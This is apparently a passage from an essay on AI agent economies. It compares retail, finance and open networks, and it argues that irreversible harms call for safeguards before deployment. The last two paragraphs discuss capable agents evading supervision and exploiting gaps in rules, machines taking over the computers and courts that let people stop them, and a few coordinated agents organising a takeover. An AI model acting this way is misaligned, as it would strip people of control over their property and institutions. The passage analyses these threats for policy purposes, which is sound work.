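| Domain | Better than the feasible alternatives? | Safe from ruin? |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | Probably, if buyers can compare results and switch agents | Probably, since most purchases are small and many are returnable |
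| Finance | Plausibly on ordinary days | Doubtful without halts and limits outside the model |
| Open networks | Unclear, since agents may be anonymous and nobody sets common rules | Doubtful, since an attack can spread and nobody can recall stolen data |

In retail, an agent usually replaces a person shopping with less time and information, and it can often do better. A bad agent might still overcharge its users by a few dollars for years. In finance, exchanges already have identified members, complete records and the power to stop trading, and designers can build on these controls. On open networks, designers would first have to establish who is acting for whom.

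Avoiding ruin is a much stricter standard than it sounds. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, an order can have only about a 0.1 per cent risk of permanent collapse each year. No trial of a few months could show that an agent ecosystem was that safe. So it is reasonable to judge shopping agents by how they perform in use, but to require safeguards before deployment where agents could cause irreversible harm.

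More capable agents would change these judgments in different directions. They could read contracts more carefully, catch more fraud and reach more of the bargains that Krier hopes for. They would also be harder to supervise and better at finding gaps in the rules. While people still run the computers and the courts, they can stop an agent that breaks the law. If machines took over those jobs, people would lose the leverage that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, and their property would be safe only if the machines respected it.

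Whether the machines would respect it depends partly on how many of them could act independently. Grace argues that three agents with as much combined power as everyone else could organise a takeover more easily than millions could. A million agents that run on three companies' models might be closer to three agents than to millions.
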